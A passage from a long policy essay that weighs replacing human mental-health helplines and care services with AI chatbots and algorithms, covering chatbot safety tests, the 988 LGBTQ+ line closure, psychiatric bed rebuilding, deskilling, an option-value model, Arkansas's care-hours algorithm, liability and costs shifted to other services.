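| After a chatbot | 4 | 24 | 6.0 |

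On average the chatbot looks better than the human service. Ninety people are better off with it, but the ten who most needed help have become much worse. No amount of harm to those ten could have reversed the result, because even if they had all reached the maximum score of 27, the chatbot's average would have been 6.3, still better than the human service's 6.7.

Missing data can make the chatbot look even better. The average would fall to 4 if the ten severely ill people stopped answering the questionnaire, or if the trial had excluded them from the start. To detect the harm, researchers would have to recruit enough severely ill people and report their results separately.

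On the quality of replies, the best model in DistressBench met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, but it met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. With about ten criteria per conversation, a model can score a high average and still often miss at least one. For the typical model, the two figures were 71.4% and 2.3%. The 2.3% overstates the problem, because nearly every model left out a disclaimer that the test always required. Leaving out a crisis number can be dangerous in a way that leaving out a disclaimer seldom is, but a manager can't tell from a total score which one was missing.

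### The objection that models keep improving

Much of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced or soon will. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, compares today's chatbots to the Model T, an early mass-market car, and calls them the worst versions we will ever see.

Insel reports tests by Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash. Ash and three versions of ChatGPT all handled direct questions about suicide well. On subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42% of the time and Ash 6%. If those figures hold up, what a chatbot is built for matters a great deal, and buyers shouldn't rely on general progress in AI alone.

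Slingshot also checked 20,000 real conversations with Ash. An AI model flagged 800 as high risk, of which Ash's own safety system had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found 80 more that were high risk, but Ash had replied appropriately in all but three of those. Insel puts the failure rate at 3 in 800, or 0.38%, and finds it reassuring. He notes that human clinicians miss many people too. About half of those who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder.

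The true rate could be higher. The AI model may have overlooked some dangerous conversations, as Insel acknowledges, and the figure is right only if Ash handled all 456 of the others well. Insel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Even a 0.38% failure rate among them would affect about 4,500 people a week.

Insel calls the evidence that chatbots work "still thin" and does not conclude that they can replace therapists. Insel would rather use them as an entry point to mental health care, to detect distress early and connect people to services, which only works if those services have staff.

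AI is likely to improve, but a newer version is not always better at a particular job. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 88.4% on DistressBench, while version 1.3 scored 84.9%. An update to Tessa's platform led the chatbot to give diet advice. Better treatment can also leave other needs unmet. Antipsychotic drugs helped patients become well enough to leave hospital, but some had nowhere to live.

The objection does weaken old evidence of failure. Noni's reply about the bridge in 2025 does not prove that a model released in late 2026 would make the same mistake. But an older model's good results don't prove that the new one would do as well either, so a provider that wants to replace its staff has to test the system it will use. As with Tessa, that would require a trial comparing the system with the human service among the people who use that service. The trial should last months and report results for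 severely ill people separately.

Showing that serious failures are rare takes many test conversations. If a chatbot failed in one high-risk conversation in every 1,000, a test of 100 such conversations would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. If new versions of the model came out every few months, a provider would have to repeat much of this testing each time or keep using the version it had tested.

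## Why a closed service is hard to restore

A provider that dismisses its counsellors before anyone has properly tested the AI replacing them is assuming it could rehire them if the AI works poorly. NEDA has never reopened its helpline, so its case offers no evidence of how long it takes to restore a service. Better evidence comes from a crisis line for young people and from psychiatric beds, both of which American governments cut for reasons unrelated to AI and later tried to bring back.

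### The 988 line's 14-month gap

988 is the national American phone number for people in a mental health crisis. A pilot that began in 2022 let young lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ+) callers press 3 to reach a counselor trained to work with them. The option, which was also available by text and online chat, received 1.6 million contacts, according to ABC News' *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch* (2026). The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention nonprofit that helped develop the option, handled about half, and six other crisis centers handled the rest.

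The federal government ended the option on 17 July 2025, after a month's notice. Officials said the money had run out and these callers could still use the general line. Use of the option was rising at the time (KFF, *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line*, 2026). More than 200 Trevor Project employees received layoff notices (Gothamist, *LGBTQ+ suicide hotline workers in NY and NJ face layoffs*, 2025). The Trevor Project kept its separate line open, but told reporters that losing the federal money had halved its capacity (NHPR, *Trump administration ends 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people*, 2025).

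In September 2025 members of both parties introduced a bill to make the service permanent. Congress has not passed the bill, but it ordered the service restored in a spending law that provided $33.1 million for it. The law took effect in February 2026, according to the Congressional Equality Caucus' *CEC Celebrates Return of 988’s Specialized Services for LGBTQI+ Youth in Crisis* (2026). Rummler (2026) reported in *One year later, 988 still doesn’t have a hotline for LGBTQ+ youth* that the line was still closed in July. The service resumed on 30 September, 14 months after it closed and at least seven months after Congress had ordered and funded its return.

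The Trevor Project, which used to do half the work, had no role when the line reopened, according to The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026). Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988, had taken applications only from "current and active" members of the network. The Trevor Project was inactive only because the government had cancelled the service it provided, so the closure had disqualified it. Without the Trevor Project, the restoration is still incomplete in late 2026.

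Much of the delay was political, and a willing administration could probably have reopened the line months earlier. Such reluctance is a common obstacle, because the people who close a service are often still in charge when others want it back. In other respects this was an easy case. Congress had supplied the money, and the phone number, the general line and six of the seven centers had survived, whereas a charity that closes its only helpline has none of these advantages.

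Nobody has measured what harm the gap did to young people who would have pressed 3 to reach the 988 line's LGBTQ+ youth service. *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports, as background, that American suicide deaths rose by nearly 250 in 2025, to about 49,000. That figure covers people of all ages, and the option was open for more than half the year, so the rise is very weak evidence of harm.

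### Building psychiatric beds again

American states cut the number of patients in their psychiatric hospitals by tens of thousands a year, but adding beds is far slower. In 2024 Californians voted for Proposition 1, which included a bond to build places for mental health and addiction treatment. By October 2026 the state had "delivered" 6,948 residential beds, 102% of its goal, and 27,868 outpatient places, according to the Governor of California's *AFTER RECORD REDUCTIONS IN HOMELESSNESS* (2026).

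The same announcement marked the opening of the first facility built with the bond money, in San Rafael. It is an outpatient center, so the state was counting beds it had agreed to fund, none of which can have been in use yet. The state expected to open 13 more facilities by the end of 2026 and to finish construction by 2028, four years after the vote. Governor Newsom's office calls this ahead of schedule, and it may well be. The timeline is therefore a useful guide to how long such work takes with both money and political will.

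The cost per bed is harder to estimate. Since 2021 the state has awarded $6.1 billion, including money from before Proposition 1, for projects that will create 9,570 beds and 44,863 outpatient places. Dividing the whole sum by the number of beds gives about $637,000 each, but the true grant per bed must be lower because some of the money went to outpatient places. The grants pay for infrastructure, so staff wages are an additional cost.

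Local projects can be slower than the statewide totals suggest. In August 2026 a Mendocino County oversight committee learned that the county's psychiatric facility was still unfinished and could be several months from opening (Robinson, 2026, in *New Mendocino County psychiatric health facility*). Services that need less construction can also stall. Newsom promised to make public schools the centre of young people's mental health care, but five years later many schools had struggled to start the programme and hundreds more had not tried (Mai-Duc, 2026, in *Newsom Vowed To Transform Kids’ Mental Health*).

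California is mostly building new kinds of service rather than recreating the old state hospitals, so its experience is an imperfect measure of what reopening a closed service would take. A health system that had kept heating a closed ward and moved its nurses to other wards could reopen it much sooner, but keeping it ready would use up some of the savings that had justified the closure.

### When nobody agrees on what to restore

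A long closure also changes the law and people's expectations, so restoring the service can reopen the argument about whether it should exist. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), directed federal agencies to expand civil commitment, or compulsory treatment, for homeless people with serious mental illness or addiction. *Executive Order 14321 at one year*, a law firm's review, found that state law still determined whom a court could commit and that the order worked mainly through conditions on federal funding. Changing those conditions may lead to more commitments, but the people committed will still need beds.

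The second dispute concerns the rights that disabled people won during the closures. In *Olmstead* (1999), the Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification could be discrimination. Federal agencies used the ruling for many years to press states to expand community services. On 18 June 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of the Rehabilitation Act and Americans with Disabilities Act* rejected that approach, concluding that neither law requires states to treat people in integrated settings or lets federal agencies require it.

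The Treatment Advocacy Center (TAC, 2026) welcomed the opinion. Its interim director, Nina Richtman, accepted that community care is right for most people, but said that denying hospital treatment to someone "in the depths of psychosis" is abandonment. She argued that some patients have to be stabilized before they can use an outpatient clinic. She told Cronkite News that the memo only clarified the *Olmstead* ruling.

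Opponents of the Justice Department memo see it as a threat to the services that replaced the hospitals. The Bazelon Center (2026), which defends the rights of people with mental disabilities, said that a statement from an agency alone could not change those rights. Lawyers and advocates fear that states short of money could cut home and community care and return to large institutions, according to NPR's *DOJ memo stokes fear among disability advocates of a return to institutionalization* (2026). By July, Democrats in both houses of Congress were investigating the memo's origins (CBS News' *Democrats probe DOJ finding*, 2026).

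*DOJ opinion challenges Olmstead integration mandate*, a summary from the Illinois disability council ICDD, points out that the memo has not changed the statutes or overturned *Olmstead*. The memo also doesn't fund any hospital beds. If a state took it as permission to cut community services now, years before its new beds opened, it would repeat the mistake of the 1960s in reverse.

Richtman's argument and the Bazelon Center's are largely compatible. A country can have too few beds for people in acute psychosis and still be right to stop states from confining people who could live at home. But it is hard to restore beds without alarming people who remember that confinement, and what happened in the old hospitals gives them good reason to be alarmed.

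### What has to be rebuilt

The parts of a service take different amounts of time to restore. Some of the times below come from single cases, so they are only rough guides.

| What closure takes away | What it takes to rebuild | Example of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line | A new decision to spend, then contracts | About 7 months to pass a law and at least 7 more to reopen the 988 option |
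| Buildings | A site, construction and inspection | Two to four years from the vote, under Proposition 1 |
| Licences and memberships | A new application under current rules | The Trevor Project was still outside the 988 programme after 14 months |
| Staff | Hiring people who now have other jobs | Weeks for some posts, much longer where clinicians are scarce |
| Training posts | Experienced supervisors and enough patients | About a year for a competent Kaiser triage clinician, by the union's account; eight years after college for an American psychiatrist |
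| Tacit skill | Practice alongside someone who already has it | Unknown |
| Referral links | Telling everyone who used to send people | Other organizations still listed NEDA's old number after three years |

Many of these steps depend on others, so the total delay can be longer than the delay in any single row. A clinic can't train anyone until it has supervisors, and can't hire supervisors until it has a budget and a licence. Officials can shorten the delay by skipping steps, as Gauteng's did when they licensed charities without inspecting them, but this doesn't restore the old service.

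Closing only part of a service avoids many of these delays. When the bed cuts that accompanied Friern's closure led to a crisis, managers could reverse the cuts because London still had admission wards and staff to run them.

### Skills that fade without practice

Skill can also decline while staff are still in their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Working without it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

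That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors, within months. But the study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one (with and without AI), and tired doctors miss more growths. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a very different skill from noticing that a caller has gone quiet.

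If therapists lose skill in the same way, the staff a provider keeps as backup may become less able to step in. This matters most where automation spreads gradually, as with Kaiser's shrinking triage team. A complete closure removes the practice altogether.

Three papers from 2026 try to explain why managers might not notice a loss of capability. Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls the first stage masking, because good output hides the loss. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that they have replaced the ability needed to produce it, and hire fewer people. In the later stage, called erosion, problems build up as the remaining staff spend time checking the AI's output, experienced people leave with what they know, and fewer beginners learn the job.

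If chatbots treat people with mild anxiety and therapists specialize in severe illness, as Frances recommends, trainee therapists lose the easier cases they could start on. A service might then have to train them to treat severe illness without much of the practice that used to come first. Simulated patients could replace some of that practice, though nobody knows how much.

Rohde's paper is a synthesis with no new data, and most of its evidence comes from software development, where the tools have improved quickly. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) argues that lost skills would matter even if AI improved until it did every task perfectly. People would still have to decide what the task should be, judge whether the result was acceptable, and change the arrangement if it was not. Yao uses the term "capacity dissolution" for cases where the work still gets done but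 people's ability to explain, challenge or repair it fades.

Yao accepts that some old skills can be lost. Almost nobody misses calculating with logarithm tables, and a doctor need not work out every risk score by hand. But someone must still be able to notice when a score makes no sense and do something about it. If automated triage recommends a self-care app to a patient who needs a doctor today, someone must be able to spot the mistake. Yao also argues that a formal right to refuse the automated route is worth little if refusing means a long delay.

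In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) applies a similar idea to care itself, treating it as a set of skills that people keep only by practising them. These include being open to a concern before it is clear what it is, and putting a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on. A good helpline volunteer does both. However, Rousse is writing about humanity as a whole and offers a philosophical argument without measurements. Together, the four papers give a plausible account of how a service could lose its skills unnoticed, but only the colonoscopy study has data, and it did not study this kind of care.

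### What it is worth to wait

A provider may still be right to replace a human service that would be slow to restore, because the AI may be better, and then nobody will want the old service back. Economists have a way to weigh that possible benefit against the loss of the choice to go back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that someone could develop now or preserve. Development is permanent, whereas preservation leaves both choices open while people learn more about the area's worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who doesn't mind taking risks should subtract the value of the lost choice, called the option value, from the expected benefit of development.

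Suppose a town has a counselling service worth *h* a year, which is the benefit to clients minus the running costs. An AI service would be worth *g* a year if it turns out to be good, which has probability *p*, and *b* a year if it turns out to be bad. The town is planning for two years. Closing the human service and later reopening it would result in a loss of *K*, which includes both the money spent on reopening and the harm to clients while the service is being rebuilt.

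If the town waits, it keeps its counsellors in the first year and runs a pilot that reveals whether the AI is good. In the second year it switches to a good AI, or keeps the counsellors if the AI is bad. The expected total is:

*h* + *pg* + (1 − *p*)*h*

If the town closes the service now, it gets the AI's expected value in the first year, *pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*. In the second year it keeps a good AI. With a bad one, it can either put up with it, which is worth *b*, or reopen the human service, which is worth *h* − *K*. It will choose whichever is better. Subtracting this total from the first gives the advantage of waiting:

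*h* − [*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*] + (1 − *p*) × min(*h* − *b*, *K*)

The part before "+ (1 − *p*) × min" is the gain or loss from keeping the counsellors for the first year. The rest is the chance that the AI is bad, multiplied by the cost of having closed too soon. That cost is never more than *h* − *b*, because if reopening would cost more than that, the town would do better to keep the bad AI.

Take *h* = 100, *g* = 130, *b* = 20, *p* = 0.8 and *K* = 60. The AI's expected value is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 20 = 108 a year, compared with 100 for the counsellors. Waiting is still the better choice over two years. It is worth 100 + 104 + 20 = 224, while closing now, with the chance to reopen, is worth 108 + 104 + 8 = 220. A planner who compared only the two permanent choices would close the service, because two years of AI are worth 216 and two years of counselling 200.

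The result depends heavily on the cost of reopening.

| Cost of reopening (*K*) | Closing now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 232 | 224 | Close |
| 20 | 228 | 224 | Close |
| 40 | 224 | 224 | Equal |
| 60 | 220 | 224 | Wait |
| 80 or more | 216 | 224 | Wait |

The numbers are invented, and the margin is small enough that other details could reverse the result. The town should close the service at once if the pilot cost more than 4, or if planners were more than about 82% sure that the AI was good. Waiting is only worthwhile if planners learn something from the pilot. If they spent the year learning nothing and the town switched anyway, it would end up with 208, which is worse than closing immediately. This could easily happen if the pilot left out severely ill people.

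The calculation also favours closing by assuming that a town with a bad AI finds out within a year. Gauteng's health department did not know how many of its former patients had died, and a provider that has dismissed its counsellors no longer has a human service to compare the AI with. If the town never found out, closing would be worth only 216 at any value of *K*.

### Can a provider simply roll back the software?

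Software is unusually easy to undo. A hospital takes years to build, but a company can restore last week's version of a chatbot in minutes. This makes AI safer to try than many other replacements, but withdrawing it doesn't bring back the staff. NEDA withdrew Tessa within a day but still closed its helpline. *K* is the cost of restoring what the AI replaced, and doesn't include the cost of withdrawing the AI, which was close to zero for NEDA.

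A supplier can also force a service to return to human care by withdrawing its product. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, had been available since 2017, and about 1.5 million people had used it when the company shut the app down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. Most users could look for another chatbot or a therapist, but a clinic that had replaced its counsellors with Woebot would have had neither Woebot nor counsellors.

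A buyer can reduce the risk of losing the software by running a model on its own computers or by signing a contract that guarantees access to the version it tested. These precautions help less if the software keeps running but turns out to be wrong for some patients.

### The people who lose by waiting

Waiting can also harm people. In the example, if the AI is good, the town's clients lose 30 by staying with the counsellors for the first year. In real life, that could mean months of avoidable depression, and the people affected may never know that something better was available.

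This is a strong argument for letting people use AI early, particularly where there is a waiting list, but a weaker one for closing existing services. A town can keep its counsellors and offer a chatbot to people who would otherwise get no help, which gives it much of the benefit without paying *K* later. But if the budget can't cover both, keeping the counsellors may mean that fewer people get any help, and a planner has to include that loss in the comparison.

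Waiting is hardest to defend when the existing service does harm. If the human service in the example were worth only 60, with everything else unchanged, closing at once would be worth 216 and waiting 176. A slow closure can be unjust to patients who could already live outside, as many in the old asylums could, even if it protects others who would have nowhere to go. A single figure for the whole service can obscure the conflict between these two groups.

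The case for waiting also ends once a good pilot has shown that the AI is better for the people who use the service, including the most severely ill. After that, the town loses 30 for each further year it keeps the old service.

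## Who absorbs the failures of automated care

A parent, a helpline volunteer or an ambulance crew often deals with the result when an automated service fails someone, and none of them has any reason to report the failure to the company that runs the service. Families, police and jails took on similar work after American psychiatric hospitals closed. Human helplines now seem to be dealing with some of the failures of chatbots.

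### An Irish text line

The Irish youth charity spunout runs Text About It, a free 24-hour text line staffed by trained volunteers under clinical supervision. In October 2026 the charity said that chatbots were referring more young people to it, and that these young people arrived "at a higher rate of distress" (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). Volunteers need longer to calm them, and call the emergency services if that fails.

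The charity had published figures on rising risk a few months earlier, in spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026). The first row below comes from spunout's February press release (2026), and the rest come from the report.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Conversations, 2025 compared with 2024 | +9.4% |
| Conversations involving imminent risk, over the past year | +29% |
| Emergency interventions, over the past year | +30% |
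| Reports to the child protection agency, over the past year | +39% |
| Emergency interventions, first quarter of 2026 compared with 2025 | +72% |

Emergency interventions grew faster than conversations, so if both growth figures cover the same period, the average conversation was about 19% more likely to end in an intervention than a year earlier. Interventions are still uncommon. The service arranged 2,922 during its first 250,000 conversations, or about one in every 86.

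None of these figures shows how many people were referred by chatbots. The charity's report says such referrals are rising, based on its own data and on partner services in Britain, the United States and Canada, but gives no number. Its breakdown of how texters heard about the service has categories for search engines, social media, schools and relatives, but none for chatbots.

Other changes could explain part of the rise. Text About It had begun accepting WhatsApp messages, which tend to be longer and more detailed than texts, so conversations might have become longer anyway. The Irish charity was also arguing for long-term funding, which gave it a reason to emphasize growing need. In Australia, Kids Helpline handled 5,190 crisis interventions in 2025, up 350% since 2018, according to EducationHQ's *Youths reach breaking point before seeking counselling*. That period began four years before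 ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't be the whole explanation there.

Even an accurate count of distressed referrals would not prove that the chatbots had done harm. A chatbot that works well should send the people at greatest risk to a human and help the others itself, so the people it refers would be more distressed than its average user. But they would also be more distressed if the chatbot had kept them talking for weeks while they got worse. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would need to know how ill people were when they first wrote to the chatbot and how long it took to refer them.

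Chatbots create more work for helplines, and the chatbot companies don't pay for it. Some of the work is sorting out misdirected requests. An Italian online safety helpline gets a growing number of emails from people ChatGPT has referred to it, and some write to the foundation instead, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European network. Volunteers also have to prepare for new questions. Child Helpline International's *Guidelines on Children's Use of AI for Seeking Help and Emotional Support* (2026) notes that many children now ask whether they are talking to a real person, and advises staff not to shame them for using AI.

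The mental health charity Mind (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the safeguarding concerns it has received since January involved AI, up from none before 2026. Some of the increase may come from staff who have learned to ask about AI. In a survey Mind commissioned, 31% of people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support said they preferred the chatbot, and 18% said they could not get formal support. Without a chatbot, the second group may have had no help at all.

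Human helplines fail people too. Newstalk (2025) reported a complaint about how the Irish text service responded to a man who said he was a horrible person and had "plans for January". The service praised his strength and the peace his plan would bring him, then closed the chat. A woman who read the exchange suspected that AI had written the replies, though the charity describes its service as human-to-human. A fair comparison with chatbots would have to count mistakes like this one too.

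### What therapists report

Psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists polled by the British Psychological Society reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). Seven in ten of the 197 respondents were somewhat or very concerned about this. Four-fifths worried that clients were becoming too reliant on AI, and 76% said it was harming clients' wellbeing.

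Even if the society had chosen its 197 respondents at random, the 76% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Practitioners who were already worried may also have been more likely to answer. Oddly, more respondents said AI was harming clients than said they were concerned about its use, so the two figures may not cover the same people.

A larger American survey has a similar weakness. The American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 psychologists to take part in April 2026, but only 1,242 (less than 6%) finished. Of these, 77% said their patients used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, though some of those patients used it for fun or company. In Britain, 19% of therapists in a survey for BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* knew of children who had received harmful advice. The share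 of children who received such advice could be much smaller.

These surveys are good evidence that therapists now spend some time dealing with what chatbots have told their clients. But therapists hear little about chatbot users who never see a therapist, so the surveys are weak evidence of how often chatbots do harm.

### How an algorithm set care hours in Arkansas

Unlike most people who use a chatbot, disabled people in Arkansas could not opt out when the state began using an algorithm in 2016 to decide how many hours of home care they would get. Medicaid paid for carers to help them with tasks such as washing, dressing and getting out of bed. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement.

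*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, a former town alderman with cerebral palsy who needs help to eat, dress and change position. The state cut the care it paid his parents to provide from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. The money no longer covered his mother's work, and the family began to consider a nursing home, which Ledgerwood said would destroy his life.

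An assessor still visited each person and filled in a long questionnaire. The software then used some of the answers to put the person into one of a fixed set of groups, each with its own number of care hours. *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients from Legal Aid of Arkansas, lists some of the answers that counted, including devices such as a ventilator, diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, treatments such as dialysis, and how much help the person needed to move in bed, use the toilet and eat. "Eating" meant only getting food into the mouth, so being unable to cook didn't count under that item. For someone near the boundary between two groups, one different answer could mean many fewer hours of care.

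Lawsuits exposed errors in the system. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, so hundreds of people were assigned the wrong hours of care, mostly too few. A contractor had installed a version that left out problems related to diabetes. Some mistakes came from the assessors' answers. One assessor recorded that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems. A nurse with the power to set the hours could have seen that this person needed more help.

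The people who sued said they had lost 43% of their hours of care on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said most recipients had gone from about eight hours a day to about five, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. State officials answered that a substantial share of people had gained hours, but recipients said the state had produced no data on how many gained or lost.

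State officials made a reasonable argument for the change, saying that nurses' discretion allowed favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although recipients pointed to a lack of evidence for this in Arkansas. Brant Fries, a public health professor at the University of Michigan who developed such systems, defended the method in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* as a research-backed way to share out limited care. But he had advised states to let existing recipients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some room to change the results. He called Arkansas's decision to ignore this advice "really stupid".

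Seven recipients sued in January 2017, a year after the algorithm came into use. In February a judge temporarily stopped the state from cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court later upheld that order. The order covered only those seven. On 14 May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Other recipients had therefore waited more than two years for protection. The judge ruled that the state had given the public inadequate notice of the change, but did not decide whether the algorithm was fair.

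Even then, Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement. A federal official wrote that Washington had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported. The state later adopted a simpler system that also used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers, reports that the new system found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost it before they could appeal.

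Idaho had similar trouble with a formula it built to set budgets for disabled people's care. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%, and the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. More than 4,000 people became part of a lawsuit. The judge found that the state had based the formula on a small, unrepresentative set of data and had failed to update it every year, though it knew it should. Idaho also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs, so complaints and lawsuits were its only reliable way to learn that the formula was failing.

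New tools can also help people whom the old rules excluded. In Nebraska, a new disability assessment made more than 700 people newly eligible, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*, while hundreds of others lost benefits. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that more American states are now using AI for benefits work, partly because Medicaid and food aid will require more frequent checks on recipients from 2027. An eligible person can then lose their benefits because of a small mismatch between the incomes on two forms.

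### Should an assessor be able to overrule the tool?

Since November 2025, Australia has used a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool to help decide how much government-funded care older people receive at home. As in Arkansas, an assessor visits and records the answers, and a formula converts them into a funding level. Assessors and advocates for older people objected that assessors could not override a level they thought was wrong.

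A ban on overrides makes it more likely that two people with the same answers get the same help, whichever assessor they see. It also stops assessors from raising everyone's level out of sympathy, which would use up money meant for people still waiting. But under the ban, an older person who is given too low a level has to find the mistake and ask for a review, and gets too little help in the meantime. People with dementia and no close relatives are the least likely to be able to find the mistake and ask for a review.

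A government could instead let assessors override the formula if they give a written reason, and count the overrides. If Arkansas had done this, a cluster of overrides for people with cerebral palsy might have revealed the coding error within months. Overrides would bring back some of the inconsistency the formula was meant to remove, but a record of them would at least show where it occurred.

### Who is legally responsible

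A human service often has legal duties that a chatbot does not take over. The charity Text About It must report child protection concerns under Irish law, and it made 1,303 such reports in five years. The charity points out that chatbots are not designed to start a safeguarding or emergency response.

People harmed by a chatbot, or their families, may be able to sue the company that made it. In August 2026 many AI companies faced lawsuits from relatives of people who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The families claim the chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported it. In American law such claims usually rest on negligence (the company failed to take reasonable care) or product liability (it sold a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings).

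Product liability depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided who was at fault.

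Families also have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which is difficult when the person was already ill. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. A person in crisis may be unable to act on such warnings, which makes it hard to say what a company owes a user who keeps returning after receiving them.

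An organization that replaces staff with a chatbot is in a weaker legal position than a company that offers one to the general public, because it has invited its clients to rely on the tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. A health provider could face a similar argument with far more at stake. It might recover some of the cost from its supplier, depending on their contract, but NEDA and the company behind Tessa disagreed about whether their contract covered the change that led to the diet advice.

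In Britain it is not yet clear which chatbots the main online safety law covers. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* asks the government to say which chatbots are excluded and to extend the law to all of them. The charity also wants shorter waits for health care, so that people in distress don't turn to AI as a last resort.

Lawsuits can only address failures that someone discovers. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she had been suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had acted as a therapist called Harry. It had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. Her parents chose not to sue.

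*ai chatbots and teens' mental health* (Moen, 2026) cites a survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which 63.3% of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. OpenAI has introduced a feature that can alert a person the user trusts in a crisis, but *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up. When the alert works, a friend or relative has to handle the emergency, perhaps in the middle of the night and without training.

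### How a saving can cost more than it saves

An operator's accounts include what it spends on its own service. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a counselling line handles 20,000 people a year at £20 each, and a chatbot can handle them for £2 each. The operator saves £360,000. Suppose also that 400 of those people, or 2%, need help elsewhere that they would not have needed with the counsellors.

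| Who pays | Extra people | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other helplines | 250 | £40 | £10,000 |
| Ambulances and emergency departments | 100 | £700 | £70,000 |
| Hospital wards | 50 | £6,000 | £300,000 |

The other services spend £380,000, so the change costs £20,000 more than it saves, even before counting relatives' time or the harm to the patients. But if the share were 1.8% instead of 2% (40 fewer people out of 20,000), with the same mix of cases, the chatbot would save £18,000 overall. The operator's accounts would show the same £360,000 saving either way.

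Automated care can also reduce costs for other services. A chatbot that answers at three in the morning may prevent some emergency department visits, which benefits the hospital even though it doesn't pay for the chatbot. A full account has to include both these savings and the costs shifted to others.

In home care, relatives may provide the missing help without pay. Ledgerwood lost 24 paid hours a week, or about 1,250 a year. If his mother kept covering those hours, the state would record a saving while her work went unrecorded. If he had moved to a nursing home, the saving might have disappeared, because home care generally costs the state less, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

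Much of the data needed to detect these failures already exists, but in separate places. The operator knows who used the chatbot, what it told them and who stopped replying. Hospitals and ambulance services know who needed emergency care, and registries record deaths. Unlike Kaiser, most operators would need an agreement to link their records with those of other organizations. They would also need a comparison group that still had the human service, which they could get for a time by introducing the tool in some districts before others.

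For home care, a state would need to record how many hours of care each person gained or lost, how many appeals succeeded, who moved to a nursing home, and how much unpaid care relatives gave, which only a survey of families would show.

Linking records is harder for services that promise anonymity. A quarter of Text About It's users said they wanted to talk to someone who didn't know them, and some might stay away if the service matched their messages with hospital files. But a helpline can ask people how they found it without asking their names. Adding chatbots as an answer to that question would let the Irish charity count the referrals it describes, and compare how often conversations with those people and with others end in an emergency call.

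## What separated the better closures from the worse, and what follows for AI

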